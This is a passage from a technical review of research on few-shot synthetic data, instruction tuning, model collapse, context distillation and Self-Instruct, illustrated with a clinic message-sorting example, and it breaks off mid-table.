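Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources to test steering. In many of them, the model must predict a particular person's next answer from that person's earlier ones. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For the instruction-tuned versions, they tried three prompt formats and kept the best result, which gave those versions an advantage. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of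 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7 (these counts add up to 75, not 76). Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains for.

The pattern reversed on eight ordinary ability tests, where instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So instruction-tuned models can still use examples to infer the task, but they have more trouble when the examples conflict with their priors.

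After instruction tuning, the Gemma model's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to a survey of values fell only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical probability it assigned to the answer a person gave fell from about 22% to under 2%. Log loss is more relevant to data generation because a model writing data samples from its whole distribution, whereas accuracy depends only on its top choice. The higher loss suggests that the tuned model, used as a teacher, would invent the same sort of patient again and again.

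Sorensen and colleagues also measured generation directly, using 22 tasks with many possible answers that a program could check. They asked each model for 100 answers and counted the distinct valid ones, a number they call the yield. The table gives averages over the three model families.

| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
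| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| After Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Without examples, the base models produced mostly invalid answers. Prompts with the description and three examples raised their yield more than sevenfold. The instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time even without examples, but they kept repeating the same ones. Examples nearly doubled their yield. Repetition is probably less of a problem for the clinic than these tasks suggest, because Sorensen and colleagues counted only exact duplicates, which are rarer among long messages than among short answers. But two patients' messages can differ in every word and still describe the same symptom, such as a tight chest.

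Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, fine-tunes a base model on sequences that contain a task description followed by examples in random order, and computes the loss only on the outputs. The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the description allows. It can narrow its predictions as examples accumulate. On held-out tasks, this mostly preserved the base model's steerability but did little to improve it. Accuracy was unchanged in 10 of 15 comparisons, higher in 3 and lower in 2. The clearest benefit was in generating varied, valid answers from a description alone.

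One of their ablations suggests that instruction tuning hides variety rather than destroying it. When they started from the instruction-tuned weights instead of the base weights, the yields in the three settings were 33.4, 42.0 and 45.2, nearly as high as before, so a modest amount of further training made the model's answers varied again. That training took about 38,800 sequences, however, and putting three seeds in a prompt had a much smaller effect.

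Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer followed up on the loss of steerability in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026) by deliberately causing it. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which one answer reflects one side of a cultural value, such as individualism, and the other reflects the opposite side. They fine-tuned models to pick the same side every time. Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose that side on nearly all new questions that didn't indicate which side to take. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse.

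As training went on, the models also became unable to answer from the other side when prompted to, so users could no longer override the strong default. Most of these failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the other side, not because they refused. In Llama 3.1, the ability to identify the other side's answer and the ability to give it both fell to near zero. A small amount of training on identification alone brought both back above 90% on new questions and left the default mostly unchanged. The identification prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so some of the recovery in steering may come from practice on similar prompts.

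Dierking and colleagues used explicit instructions rather than worked examples, and their models did not write any training data. For the clinic, their result raises a concern about the student more than the teacher. Fine-tuning the student on thousands of answers that all follow one rule could make it harder to switch to a different rule later, even with a clear instruction.

### Choosing the seeds and correcting the output

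If three arbitrary seeds give narrow data, a developer could choose the seeds more carefully. In *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*, Lopez, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this with chest X-ray reports. They sorted 5,000 real reports into 50 clusters by their embeddings, took one representative report from each, and prompted an instruction-tuned model with five of these at a time. They then trained a small classifier on 50 real and 375 generated reports to detect five conditions, such as pneumonia.

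Their score, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random report with the condition above a random report without it. It was 0.94 with varied seeds, 0.88 with randomly chosen seeds and 0.90 with no seeds, so random seeds did no better than none, and possibly a little worse. With real reports instead of generated ones, it was 0.98.

In the same study, seeds made generated reports look more real to a clinician, but embedding similarity mostly didn't reflect this, which is a reason to distrust it. Reports written from varied seeds and those written without seeds had the same embedding similarity to real reports, 0.82, while those from random seeds scored lower, at 0.73. But when a clinician tried to tell generated reports from real ones, the clinician caught 96% of the generated reports written without seeds, and only 52% of those from varied seeds and 56% of those from random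 seeds, which is hardly better than guessing.

Ren, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, correct the data both before and after generation. Their method repeatedly picks the real examples that are least like those it has already used, has a language model summarise their features (style and subject, for instance), and generates new text from the summaries. It then gives every generated example $j$ a weight $w_j$ that makes the weighted average of the generated embeddings $e'_j$ match the average of the real embeddings $e_i$. In simplified form, the weights minimise

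$$\Big\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, e'_j \Big\|^2$$

For the clinic, each label makes up a third of the generated messages, but the real shares are 10% urgent, 60% appointments and 30% prescriptions. Matching the real shares would take weights of 0.3, 1.8 and 0.9, respectively. Weighting cannot add kinds of messages that the model never generated.

Adding the generated data to real training data raised a small classifier's accuracy from 92.48% to 93.30% on film reviews, from 92.86% to 94.75% on news topics and from 82.04% to 83.81% on product reviews. Data from simple prompting raised accuracy less, to 92.64%, 94.03% and 82.74%. Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to a closer match with real data, but their measurements only partly support this. On news topics and product reviews, the data from simple prompting were closer to the real data by Wasserstein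 distance but trained a less accurate classifier.

Another way to get variety is to put a different real document into every prompt. *SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) retrieved product descriptions and had a model write a review based on each. Ordinary few-shot prompting, even with 32 examples, produced bland reviews that could have been about almost any product. They contained 5% of the distinct names (of companies, people and so on) found in a sample of real reviews, compared with 12% when the prompts included retrieved descriptions. Averaged over six classification tasks, a student model scored 80.05% when trained on the few-shot data, 81.38% on the retrieval-based data and 89.43% on real data.

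Divekar and Durrett also trained a student on only the seed examples, 50 or 100 per class, and it averaged 80.25%. The thousands of examples generated by few-shot prompting therefore added nothing, on average, to what the student could learn from the seeds. The generator was Llama 2, which is now very old, and a current model would probably write better reviews. Still, few papers on generated data include this comparison, though it is easy to run. It would be less informative for the clinic, where three seeds are too few to train on.

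*SoftSRV* (DeSalvo, Kagy and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written prompt with vectors that do not correspond to any words, and adjusts them until the generating model's output resembles a sample of real questions. Students trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on data from hand-written prompts. But the method needed between 384 and 9,427 real questions, so it is not few-shot.

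All of these methods take information about the target domain from a collection of real text. This is consistent with the information limit, which allows gains from an outside source, but it departs from the premise that three examples are enough. In practice, the real text may be easy to get. A clinic with three labelled messages probably has thousands of unlabelled ones in its inbox, and the developer could have the model label those instead of inventing new ones.

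### Repeated rounds of generation and training

Some developers repeat the procedure, using the model trained in one round to generate the data for the next. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) traces the idea of model collapse to Shumailov and colleagues, who found in 2023 that each new model drifts further from the original data and that rare cases disappear first.

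Repeated training on generated data can eliminate rare types of message even when no model is biased against them. Suppose one patient message in 2,000 concerns a reaction to a vaccine, and the model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A set of 5,000 generated messages will contain 2.5 such messages on average, but there is an 8% chance that it contains none. If there are none, a student that copies the frequencies in its training data will never write one, and neither will any of its successors. If there is one, its share in the next round is 1 in 5,000, and the chance of losing it rises to 37%.

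Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that keeping the original human data in the training set can prevent the collapse. Rare real messages can't vanish if they are included in every round. This argument is convincing for a developer with a large body of real text, but it is much less useful to the clinic, which has only three real messages, none of them about vaccines.

Proskurina and colleagues looked for harm that appears before the collapse. They trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In the few-shot version, each prompt contained three real biographies, with a new selection each time. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real biography, so nearly half of the resulting text was human-written. After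 every round, they had the model identify people's professions and compared its success rates for men and women in each profession. Their bias score is the average of the squared differences between those rates.

In the seeded version, the bias score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over the five rounds. In the few-shot version, it peaked at 18.82 in round 2 and then fell to 13.45, almost where it began. This fall was probably not a recovery, because the model's other scores fell over the same rounds. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, dropped from 42.14% to 24.63%, about the level of guessing among four options. Its accuracy in identifying professions dropped from 80.05% to 71.66%. As the model got worse at identifying professions, it may also have lost some of its stereotypes about them.

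The seeded model, with much more human text in its training data, ended at 32.08% on MMLU. This gives some support to the reply about keeping real data, although the model's bias still grew. Drawing new real examples for every few-shot prompt did not prevent the decline in knowledge. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted from the same weights in each round and passed on only the data, the few-shot model kept most of its knowledge, at 37.31%, but its bias score still rose to 18.90.

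Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, is the usual warning sign, but it improved in every round of the few-shot version, from 16.07 to 11.3. Proskurina and colleagues computed it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the biographies had become more predictable. The bias scores are also noisy. In the seeded version, the score barely moved for two rounds and then rose from 15.9 to 20.37 in a single round. Because the study used one small model and one dataset, the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

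### Narrow data and the student

These measurements can't establish that a narrow dataset produces a student with narrow abilities. If the elicitation account is right, a few hundred repetitive messages might be enough to bring out an ability that also works on messages outside the dataset.

In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, a student model trained on the less varied of two datasets scored 24.9%, while one trained on the more varied dataset scored 20.6%. An 8-billion-parameter base model had helped write the less varied dataset. Divekar and Durrett more than doubled the share of real names in their data, but accuracy rose by little more than one point.

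The opposite can also happen, where the questions vary but the answers all lean the same way. Dierking and colleagues trained their models on questions from several areas of everyday life, and the one-sided answers were enough to cause a collapse that extended to questions about work and family, which they had left out of training. A developer who measured only the variety of the questions would not have predicted this.

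## Experiments that remove the prompt after training

Context distillation experiments test how much of a prompt's effect a student model keeps without the prompt, so they give more direct evidence of what the student learns than measurements of its data do. In most of them, the student kept much of the prompt's effect on new inputs for the task it had trained on. There is much less evidence that the student had learned to follow an instruction.

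### Moving a prompt into the weights

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had a prompt of 14 conversations in which an assistant behaved well, and they wanted a model that behaved the same way without it. Write $C$ for the prompt, $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the student. Training then minimises

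$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot)\big)$$

Context distillation trains the student on what the model does after reading the prompt, which is different from training on the text of the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. A model that reads a rising list of numbers in its prompt will write the next number, but a model fine-tuned on that list becomes more likely to write the same numbers again. When people compared answers, they preferred the prompted model's to the student's about 53% of the time, so the student had lost very little.

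Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to any pair of prompts. A developer chooses a source of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a full prompt $T(x)$ for the teacher, a shorter prompt $S(x)$ for the student, and a rule $f$ that extracts the part of the teacher's output worth learning. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid T(x))}\big[\log p_\theta(f(y) \mid S(x))\big]$$

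In the clinic example, $T(x)$ contains the instruction, the three seeds and the message, $S(x)$ contains only the instruction and the message, and $f$ leaves the teacher's output unchanged. If the teacher reasons step by step before it answers, $f$ can delete the reasoning, so the student has to answer without it.

Snell and colleagues also trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which they estimated from 100 samples of each token, instead of single sampled labels. A single label for the message about the sore knee would be either "appointment" or "urgent", so the student would need many such messages to learn the teacher's 70/30 split. Matching the probabilities makes learning more efficient but adds no information about the receptionist's rule.

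### Students without an instruction

In the first experiment by Snell and colleagues, the teacher generated the inputs from a few-shot prompt, as the clinic's model does. The teacher was an 11-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on a large collection of language tasks. They tested it on ten tasks outside that training. For each task, the teacher's prompt held a description, two good answers and two bad ones, while the student's prompt held only the raw input. The teacher scored 43.4 ROUGE-L. The student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 afterwards, so training closed about three quarters of the gap.

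This is a large gain, but the starting score of 9.0 was easy to beat. A film review alone doesn't indicate whether the model should summarise, translate or rate it. The clinic's student starts with an instruction, so it would probably have less to gain. The experiment also can't measure how well the student follows instructions, because the student never received any.

A second experiment tested whether students gain more when the prompt is more useful. The teacher's prompt now included explanations of why the sample answers were right or wrong, and the student's prompt was the same without the explanations. Across the ten tasks, the student tended to gain more from training when the explanations helped the teacher more ($r = 0.75$). This fits the theory that the student's gain comes from the difference between the two prompts. However, Snell and colleagues calculated the teacher's benefit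 and the student's gain by subtracting the same baseline score. If that score was too low by chance on some task, both results would be too high, which would produce some correlation even without a real effect.

The result most relevant to the clinic comes from comparing context distillation with the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on the seeds. Incoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on code, had to turn English questions about a database into queries in the database language SQL. The scores are the percentages of the model's queries that matched the correct query.

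| Model | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the examples in its prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| Student before training | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Student after context distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Model fine-tuned directly on the examples | 13.4 | 18.9 |

Much of the student's rise from 0.3% may come from learning to respond with a query, since its prompt contained only the layout of the database and a question. Direct fine-tuning teaches this too, so it is a less likely explanation for the gap of about nine points between the two methods. Snell and colleagues also reported the best epoch (pass through the examples) for direct fine-tuning, which favoured that method. Divekar and Durrett found no such advantage for generated data, perhaps because their seed-only student had 50 or 100 examples per class.

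Context distillation can also combine several prompts. Snell and colleagues tested this on four databases whose descriptions were so long that only four examples fitted into a prompt. They trained the student on answers from prompts with different sets of four examples, drawn from a pool of eight. The student had four examples in its own prompt throughout, and its accuracy rose from 14.2% to 16.2%. The gain is small, but it shows that training can exceed the score with one few-shot prompt when the developer has more seed examples than fit into it.

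### The task-index experiment

A student can do well on the clinic's test without using the instruction, because every training example contains the same one. The student can reach the lowest possible loss by learning what to do with patients' messages and ignoring the rest of the prompt. Snell and colleagues tested for this problem by replacing written instructions with numbers.

They numbered four classification tasks. The teacher saw a task's full instruction, while the student saw only its number and an input. In one version, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task, and in the other, each appeared with inputs from all four. They then reassigned the numbers, trained the student again and tested it on the new assignment.

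The researchers tested the student with both right and wrong task numbers. Suppose 0 means "judge the sentiment" and 1 means "decide whether this is about sport". A student that receives a news article with the number 0 should judge its sentiment, so it should score badly if the researchers grade its answer as a decision about sport. High accuracy with the wrong number therefore means the student is choosing the task based on the kind of text it receives.

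| Student | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 48 |
| Trained on separate inputs | 68 | 61 |
| Trained on mixed inputs | 70 | 16 |

The two trained students were almost equally accurate with the right number, so they would have looked equally good on an ordinary test. But the student trained on separate inputs did nearly as well with the wrong number, so it had mostly learned to recognise inputs. Its results varied by task. On a task about causes and effects, it was more accurate with the wrong number (85%) than with the right one (77%). On a task about questions on tweets, its accuracy fell from 61% with the right number to 31% with the wrong one, so it did use the number to some extent there.

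The clinic's data has the same weakness as the separate inputs. A developer could fix it by pairing the same messages with several instructions, such as "Name any medicine the patient mentions" or "Answer yes if the patient sounds upset". The student would then have to use the instruction to choose an answer. But the student trained on mixed inputs had learned only what four arbitrary numbers stood for, and it might not know what to do with a fifth. A clinic student could likewise learn what a handful of familiar instructions stand for and not know what to do with a new one.

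### Keeping the prompt during training

A student trained on examples that still contain the teacher's prompt might come to depend on it. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work in several steps. Agents can load a "skill", a written procedure for a job such as reviewing code. The researchers collected records of agents that had used skills in real work. They trained one student on the records with the text of reusable skills removed, and another on the same records with the text left in. During testing, neither student received the skill's text, and an AI judge compared each student's work with the untrained model's.

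With the 8-billion-parameter model, the judge preferred the student trained without the text to the untrained model in 82.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for the student trained with the text. With the 72-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.4% and 35.1%, so training with the text made the larger model worse than no training. Part of the reason is that the smaller student trained with the text had learned to look for help that was unavailable in the test. It tried to load a skill in 44.5% of the tests, compared with 2.6% for the student trained without the text. Its lower score fairly reflects how it would perform without skills, but is weak evidence of whether it had learned the procedures.

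The smaller student trained without the text did equally well on 120 skills absent from its training data, winning 82.2% of comparisons. It may have transferred what it learned from one procedure to another, or it may have learned general working habits from the records, which came from real-world agents rather than the student itself. The second explanation seems more likely because the gains did not rise steadily with the number of training examples for a skill.

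Removing the text also made the smaller model less likely to load skills it still needed. Some skills contain private information or instructions for a particular system, which training on general procedures cannot replace. The model originally loaded such a skill in 50.0% of the cases that called for one, but in only 13.2% after training. Adding some records with the skills left in, one for every four without them, brought the rate back to 52.6%. Liu and colleagues used one training run per setting and one AI judgement per task, so small differences in these figures mean little.

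A student therefore seems to learn to work under the conditions it was trained in. Inoculation prompting uses this dependence for the opposite purpose, to keep an unwanted trait from appearing once the prompt is removed. This dependence is also a reason for caution about *SELF-GUIDE*, because its student has the same examples in its prompt during training and testing.

### Training on the student's own answers

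More recent methods train the student on its own answers. The clinic's student trains on answers that the teacher wrote, but during testing it has to continue from its own text. If an early sentence of a draft reply differs from anything the teacher would have written, the student has not been trained to continue from there. This mismatch between training and testing is called exposure bias.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write an answer $y$ without the prompt. The teacher then reads the prompt and the student's answer, and computes how probable each possible next token would have been at every point. With $c$ for the prompt, $q$ for the student and $p$ for the teacher, training minimises

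$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

"On-policy" means that the student, the model being trained, generates the training answers. The formula also reverses the order of student and teacher in the KL divergence. With $p$ as the teacher and $q$ as the student, the usual order gives the forward KL, $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is large when the student assigns low probability to answers the teacher often generates. The reverse KL, $\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$, is large when the student often generates answers to which the teacher assigns low probability.

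Suppose the clinic's teacher gives 49.5% probability to each of two good replies and 1% to a dangerous one. One student gives 98% to the first good reply and 1% to each of the others, while a second student gives a third to each reply. The forward KL is 1.59 for the first student and 0.36 for the second, so minimising it selects the student that sends the dangerous reply a third of the time. The reverse KL is 0.63 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so minimising that selects the student that gives one of the good replies only 1% of the time. If a student can match the teacher exactly, both measures are zero and the choice between them doesn't matter. The change should therefore matter little for the clinic's one-word labels, which also have no exposure bias, and more for long answers.

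Ye and colleagues tested the method with two system prompts (standing instructions placed before a user's message), one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and one for deciding whether a statement was harmful. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Ordinary distillation" means forward KL on the teacher's answers.

| Task and model | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
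|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy training did better in five of the six cases. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that training on the teacher's answers did substantially worse than its on-policy method.

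Surprisingly, every student in the table outperformed the prompted model it was imitating. The students trained on questions from the medical and safety datasets, using the teacher's answers rather than the correct ones. Practice on thousands of questions may have made the prompt's effect more consistent. Answer format may be another reason. The smallest model's 30.7% on yes-or-no safety questions is well below what guessing would usually achieve, so many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The safety prompt for that model specified the answer format.

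*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results. It built on the same code and tested the same six combinations of model and task, with new prompts for the Qwen model. Only one of its six on-policy students outperformed the untrained model with its prompt. The small Llama model also scored 60.8% on the safety questions without a prompt or training, about twice the earlier figure, which again suggests that the details of the set-up had a large effect. Wang, Chen and colleagues averaged the last three saved versions of each student, whereas Ye and colleagues, at least in their work on mathematics and games, picked the version with the highest test accuracy, which makes a student look better than it is. It is safer to conclude that a student can roughly match the untrained model with its prompt.

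In those mathematics and game experiments, the model also wrote the prompt. It attempted some problems and wrote down general lessons from its attempts, without seeing any correct answers to the mathematics problems. Putting these lessons in the prompt raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 75.0% to 77.6%, and the on-policy student reached 79.7%. In a separate comparison, putting the raw attempts in the prompt instead lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%.

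Students also did better when the teacher stayed fixed. When Ye and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student, the student solved 18.8% of the puzzles in a box-pushing game, compared with 53.9% with a fixed teacher. On medical questions, another model scored 50.0% with a changing teacher and 56.8% with a fixed one.

These teachers' prompts contained instructions and tips but no worked examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the clinic's case, since the teacher's prompt includes an expert's demonstration and the student's doesn't. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats giving the teacher demonstrations, solutions, feedback or instructions as versions of one method, in which extra context changes how the teacher scores the student's attempt. SIEVE applies context distillation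 to a single domain.

### Transfer beyond the training task

The main scores in these experiments measure performance on new inputs for the same task, which is the least demanding of the four levels of transfer. A few side experiments test more demanding levels.

The best evidence on rewording comes from an experiment in which Snell and colleagues gave the teacher a prompt with a false fact to adopt, and trained the student to answer accordingly without the prompt. Across 34 such facts, the share of cases in which the student favoured the new answer over the old one on reworded versions of the fact rose from 34% to 79%. But the student's score on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 80% to 48%, compared with 58% for the teacher. Because the experiment reworded facts rather than instructions, it is only indirect evidence about a clinic that changes "Label the patient's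 message" to "Which desk should deal with this?"

In one encouraging result, training on one task improved a new task in the same domain that needed the same ability. Snell and colleagues trained a teacher to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out the steps, then trained a student to give the sum directly. The student's accuracy rose from 1% to 17% at addition, and from 17% to 30% on simple word problems it had not trained on, such as counting two people's turkeys. But the teacher had learned the steps from 500 worked additions rather than from a few examples in a prompt.

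Tests in other domains have mostly measured whether training makes a model worse at following other instructions. Ye and colleagues used IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, after training on mathematics and games. A small model scored 67.3% before training, 65.1% after ordinary distillation on a navigation game and 67.1% after on-policy distillation. The larger model used for mathematics scored 81.3% before training, 81.2% after ordinary distillation and 81.7% after on-policy distillation. Both trained versions of the larger model learned their task without becoming noticeably better or worse at following other instructions. If training had made the models more ready to follow instructions in general, the scores should have risen. However, these models already followed instructions fairly well and had limited room to improve, so a base model might gain more.

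It is less clear whether on-policy training prevents damage in other domains. A student that Ye and colleagues trained on the safety prompt kept its accuracy on medical questions, scoring about four points higher on them than a student from ordinary distillation. But when Wang and colleagues trained a different model on medical questions on-policy, its safety accuracy fell substantially.

### Restoring the prompt

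If a student has absorbed a prompt, adding the prompt back should make no difference. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which presents a fast way to move documents into a model's weights, defines success as the model behaving as if the context were present. Wang and colleagues trained students by on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, and tested each student with and without the teacher's prompt.

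Restoring the prompt lowered the student's score in 8 of the 14 combinations. Four of these drops were about two points or less, including one of only 0.1 points. The other four were large. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.8% to 65.3% on medical questions, although the same prompt had raised the untrained model's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. In three of the game experiments, win rates fell by 11 to 18 points. The prompt still helped in most of the remaining combinations. It raised one student's win rate from 73.4% to 86.5%, which suggests that this student had absorbed only part of the prompt.

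Wang and colleagues also report how often the prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This rate reached 41% in one game, but chance could explain much of that, because the students' moves were partly random. If luck alone decided the games, a student that wins 64% of them could lose about 36% of replays with no change to the prompt. The fall in the overall win rate is better evidence of the prompt's effect. The medical and safety results don't have this problem, because there the students always gave their most likely answer. The prompt turned 15.7% of the small Llama model's correct medical answers into wrong ones.

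A simple explanation is that the training objective compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with it, and never includes the student with the prompt. Training changes the weights so that the model behaves well from the shorter prompt, but the full prompt was not written for those new weights. Wang and colleagues added a second term to the loss that keeps the student's answers with the prompt close to its answers without it. On medical questions, this raised the small Llama model's accuracy with the prompt from 65.3% to 75.3% and left its accuracy without the prompt almost unchanged. The term can also reduce performance where the prompt is still useful, as it did for the student with a win rate of 86.5%, which fell to 70.1%.

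"Internalised" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the student holds the prompt's content the way a person holds a memorised rule. These students had learned a new default way of answering, which could conflict with the prompt that produced it. The clinic might run into this if a receptionist put the three seeds back into the student's prompt as a precaution. It should test that combination first, particularly since the size of the effect with worked examples is uncertain. Wang and colleagues mainly used instructions and tips, and they ran each training only once.

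### Inferences that fine-tuning misses

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, then tested what else the model could infer from it. Most of the material was about invented people or used nonsense words, so that the model couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining.

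One dataset contained descriptions of fictional celebrities. For the celebrities in the test, the training sentences always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film." For other celebrities, some sentences put the name first and some put it last. When given a description of a test celebrity, the fine-tuned model almost never picked the right name. It instead chose names that had appeared as answers in training. This failure to reverse a trained fact is called the reversal curse. The untuned model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt.

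The difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning was smaller for reversing comparisons between nonsense things, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. In-context learning also did much better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". Fine-tuning gave some correct answers on syllogisms, perhaps because some valid conclusions resemble the training sentences.

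Lampinen and colleagues then built a larger set of invented facts, covering 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents. In-context learning still did better overall, but fine-tuned models could reverse some facts, probably because other documents supported the same conclusion. Both methods did poorly on categories for which the documents gave only one fact. A smaller Gemini model sometimes did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, so the advantage of in-context learning depends on how well a model uses its prompt.

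A model can write out inferences that fine-tuning misses, which is the most useful result for self-generated data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and draw conclusions from each document with the rest of the dataset in its prompt. Models fine-tuned with this text added did much better on reversals and syllogisms than models fine-tuned on the original data alone, and in many cases better than in-context learning. This doesn't conflict with the limit on information, because the original sentences already implied every valid conclusion and training only stored the results of reasoning the model had done beforehand.

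The same mechanism could explain why context distillation beat direct fine-tuning on database queries. Four examples in a prompt let the teacher work out answers to many new questions, and the student trained on those answers. Three seed examples could do the same for the clinic. But a student may not draw inferences that the teacher never wrote down. A student that has learned to label messages might be no better at writing a typical urgent message, just as a model trained to give descriptions from names couldn't give names from descriptions.

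These datasets mostly test facts, whereas the clinic wants its student to learn a task. Lampinen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a procedure, an invented operation on mathematical expressions that resembles taking a derivative. Learning from the prompt again did better with few examples, and fine-tuning improved as the number grew. Models did about as well on new combinations of rules as on familiar ones, so there was no equivalent of the reversal curse.

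Adding text to the training data was also less successful here. With eight training examples, the model improved when each answer followed a short note, written by a program, on the types of expression involved. Notes placed after the answer didn't help, so the earlier placement may have helped because the model wrote the notes as reasoning during the test. Notes written by a language model didn't help either, though Lampinen and colleagues had not tried to refine the prompt for them. For learning a task from a handful of examples, the database experiment remains the stronger evidence that self-generated data can beat training on the seeds.

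## Instruction tuning on tasks the model wrote itself

Context distillation experiments mostly test a student on the task it was trained on. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used a method called Self-Instruct, in which GPT-3 wrote tens of thousands of different tasks and was trained on its own answers. They then tested how well it followed instructions for research tasks from a separate benchmark, and its score rose almost sixfold. Much of the rise probably came from learning to give an answer and stop, but that doesn't easily explain all of it.

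### From 175 tasks to 52,445

The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. Twenty-five were classification tasks, such as judging whether a customer was satisfied. The rest asked for things like emails, unit conversions and exercise advice. The target domain was therefore almost anything a user might type. The model was the original GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters.

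GPT-3 wrote the instructions first. Each prompt listed six seed instructions and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list. Wang and colleagues included the generated instructions to get more variety.

GPT-3 then sorted the new tasks into classification and non-classification tasks, using a prompt with 31 examples already sorted this way. Classification tasks needed separate handling because GPT-3 tended to write inputs that all had the same answer. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences. For these tasks, it therefore generated a label first and then an input to fit it, as the clinic's model does. For all other tasks, it generated an input first, if the task needed one, and then the answer.

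A filter removed instructions that were too similar to existing ones, using ROUGE-L. Suppose two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, and $L$ is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In its usual form, ROUGE-L is then

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

A new instruction entered the pool only if it scored below 0.7 (70 on the 0 to 100 scale) against every instruction already in it. "Label the customer's message as urgent, appointment or prescription" would score about 0.9 against the clinic's instruction, so the filter would reject it. "Which desk should deal with this message?" would score about 0.1 and pass, although the sorting task is the same. The filter enforces variety of wording directly and variety of tasks only indirectly.

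Other rules removed tasks about images, exact duplicates and answers that repeated the input. The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, which cost about $600 to generate. The answers averaged 19 words.

When GPT-3 wrote an answer, its prompt contained worked examples of other tasks, but none of the task it was answering. The student was trained to produce that answer from the instruction and input, without the examples, which is a form of context distillation. The clinic's three seed messages carry information about one sorting rule, whereas the examples in Self-Instruct mainly show how to respond to an instruction. If a student learns how to do this, the benefit should extend to instructions it has never seen.

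### Scores on unseen tasks

The test used 119 English tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a large collection of language research tasks with written definitions. Each prompt contained only a task's definition and one input.

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, untrained | 6.8 |
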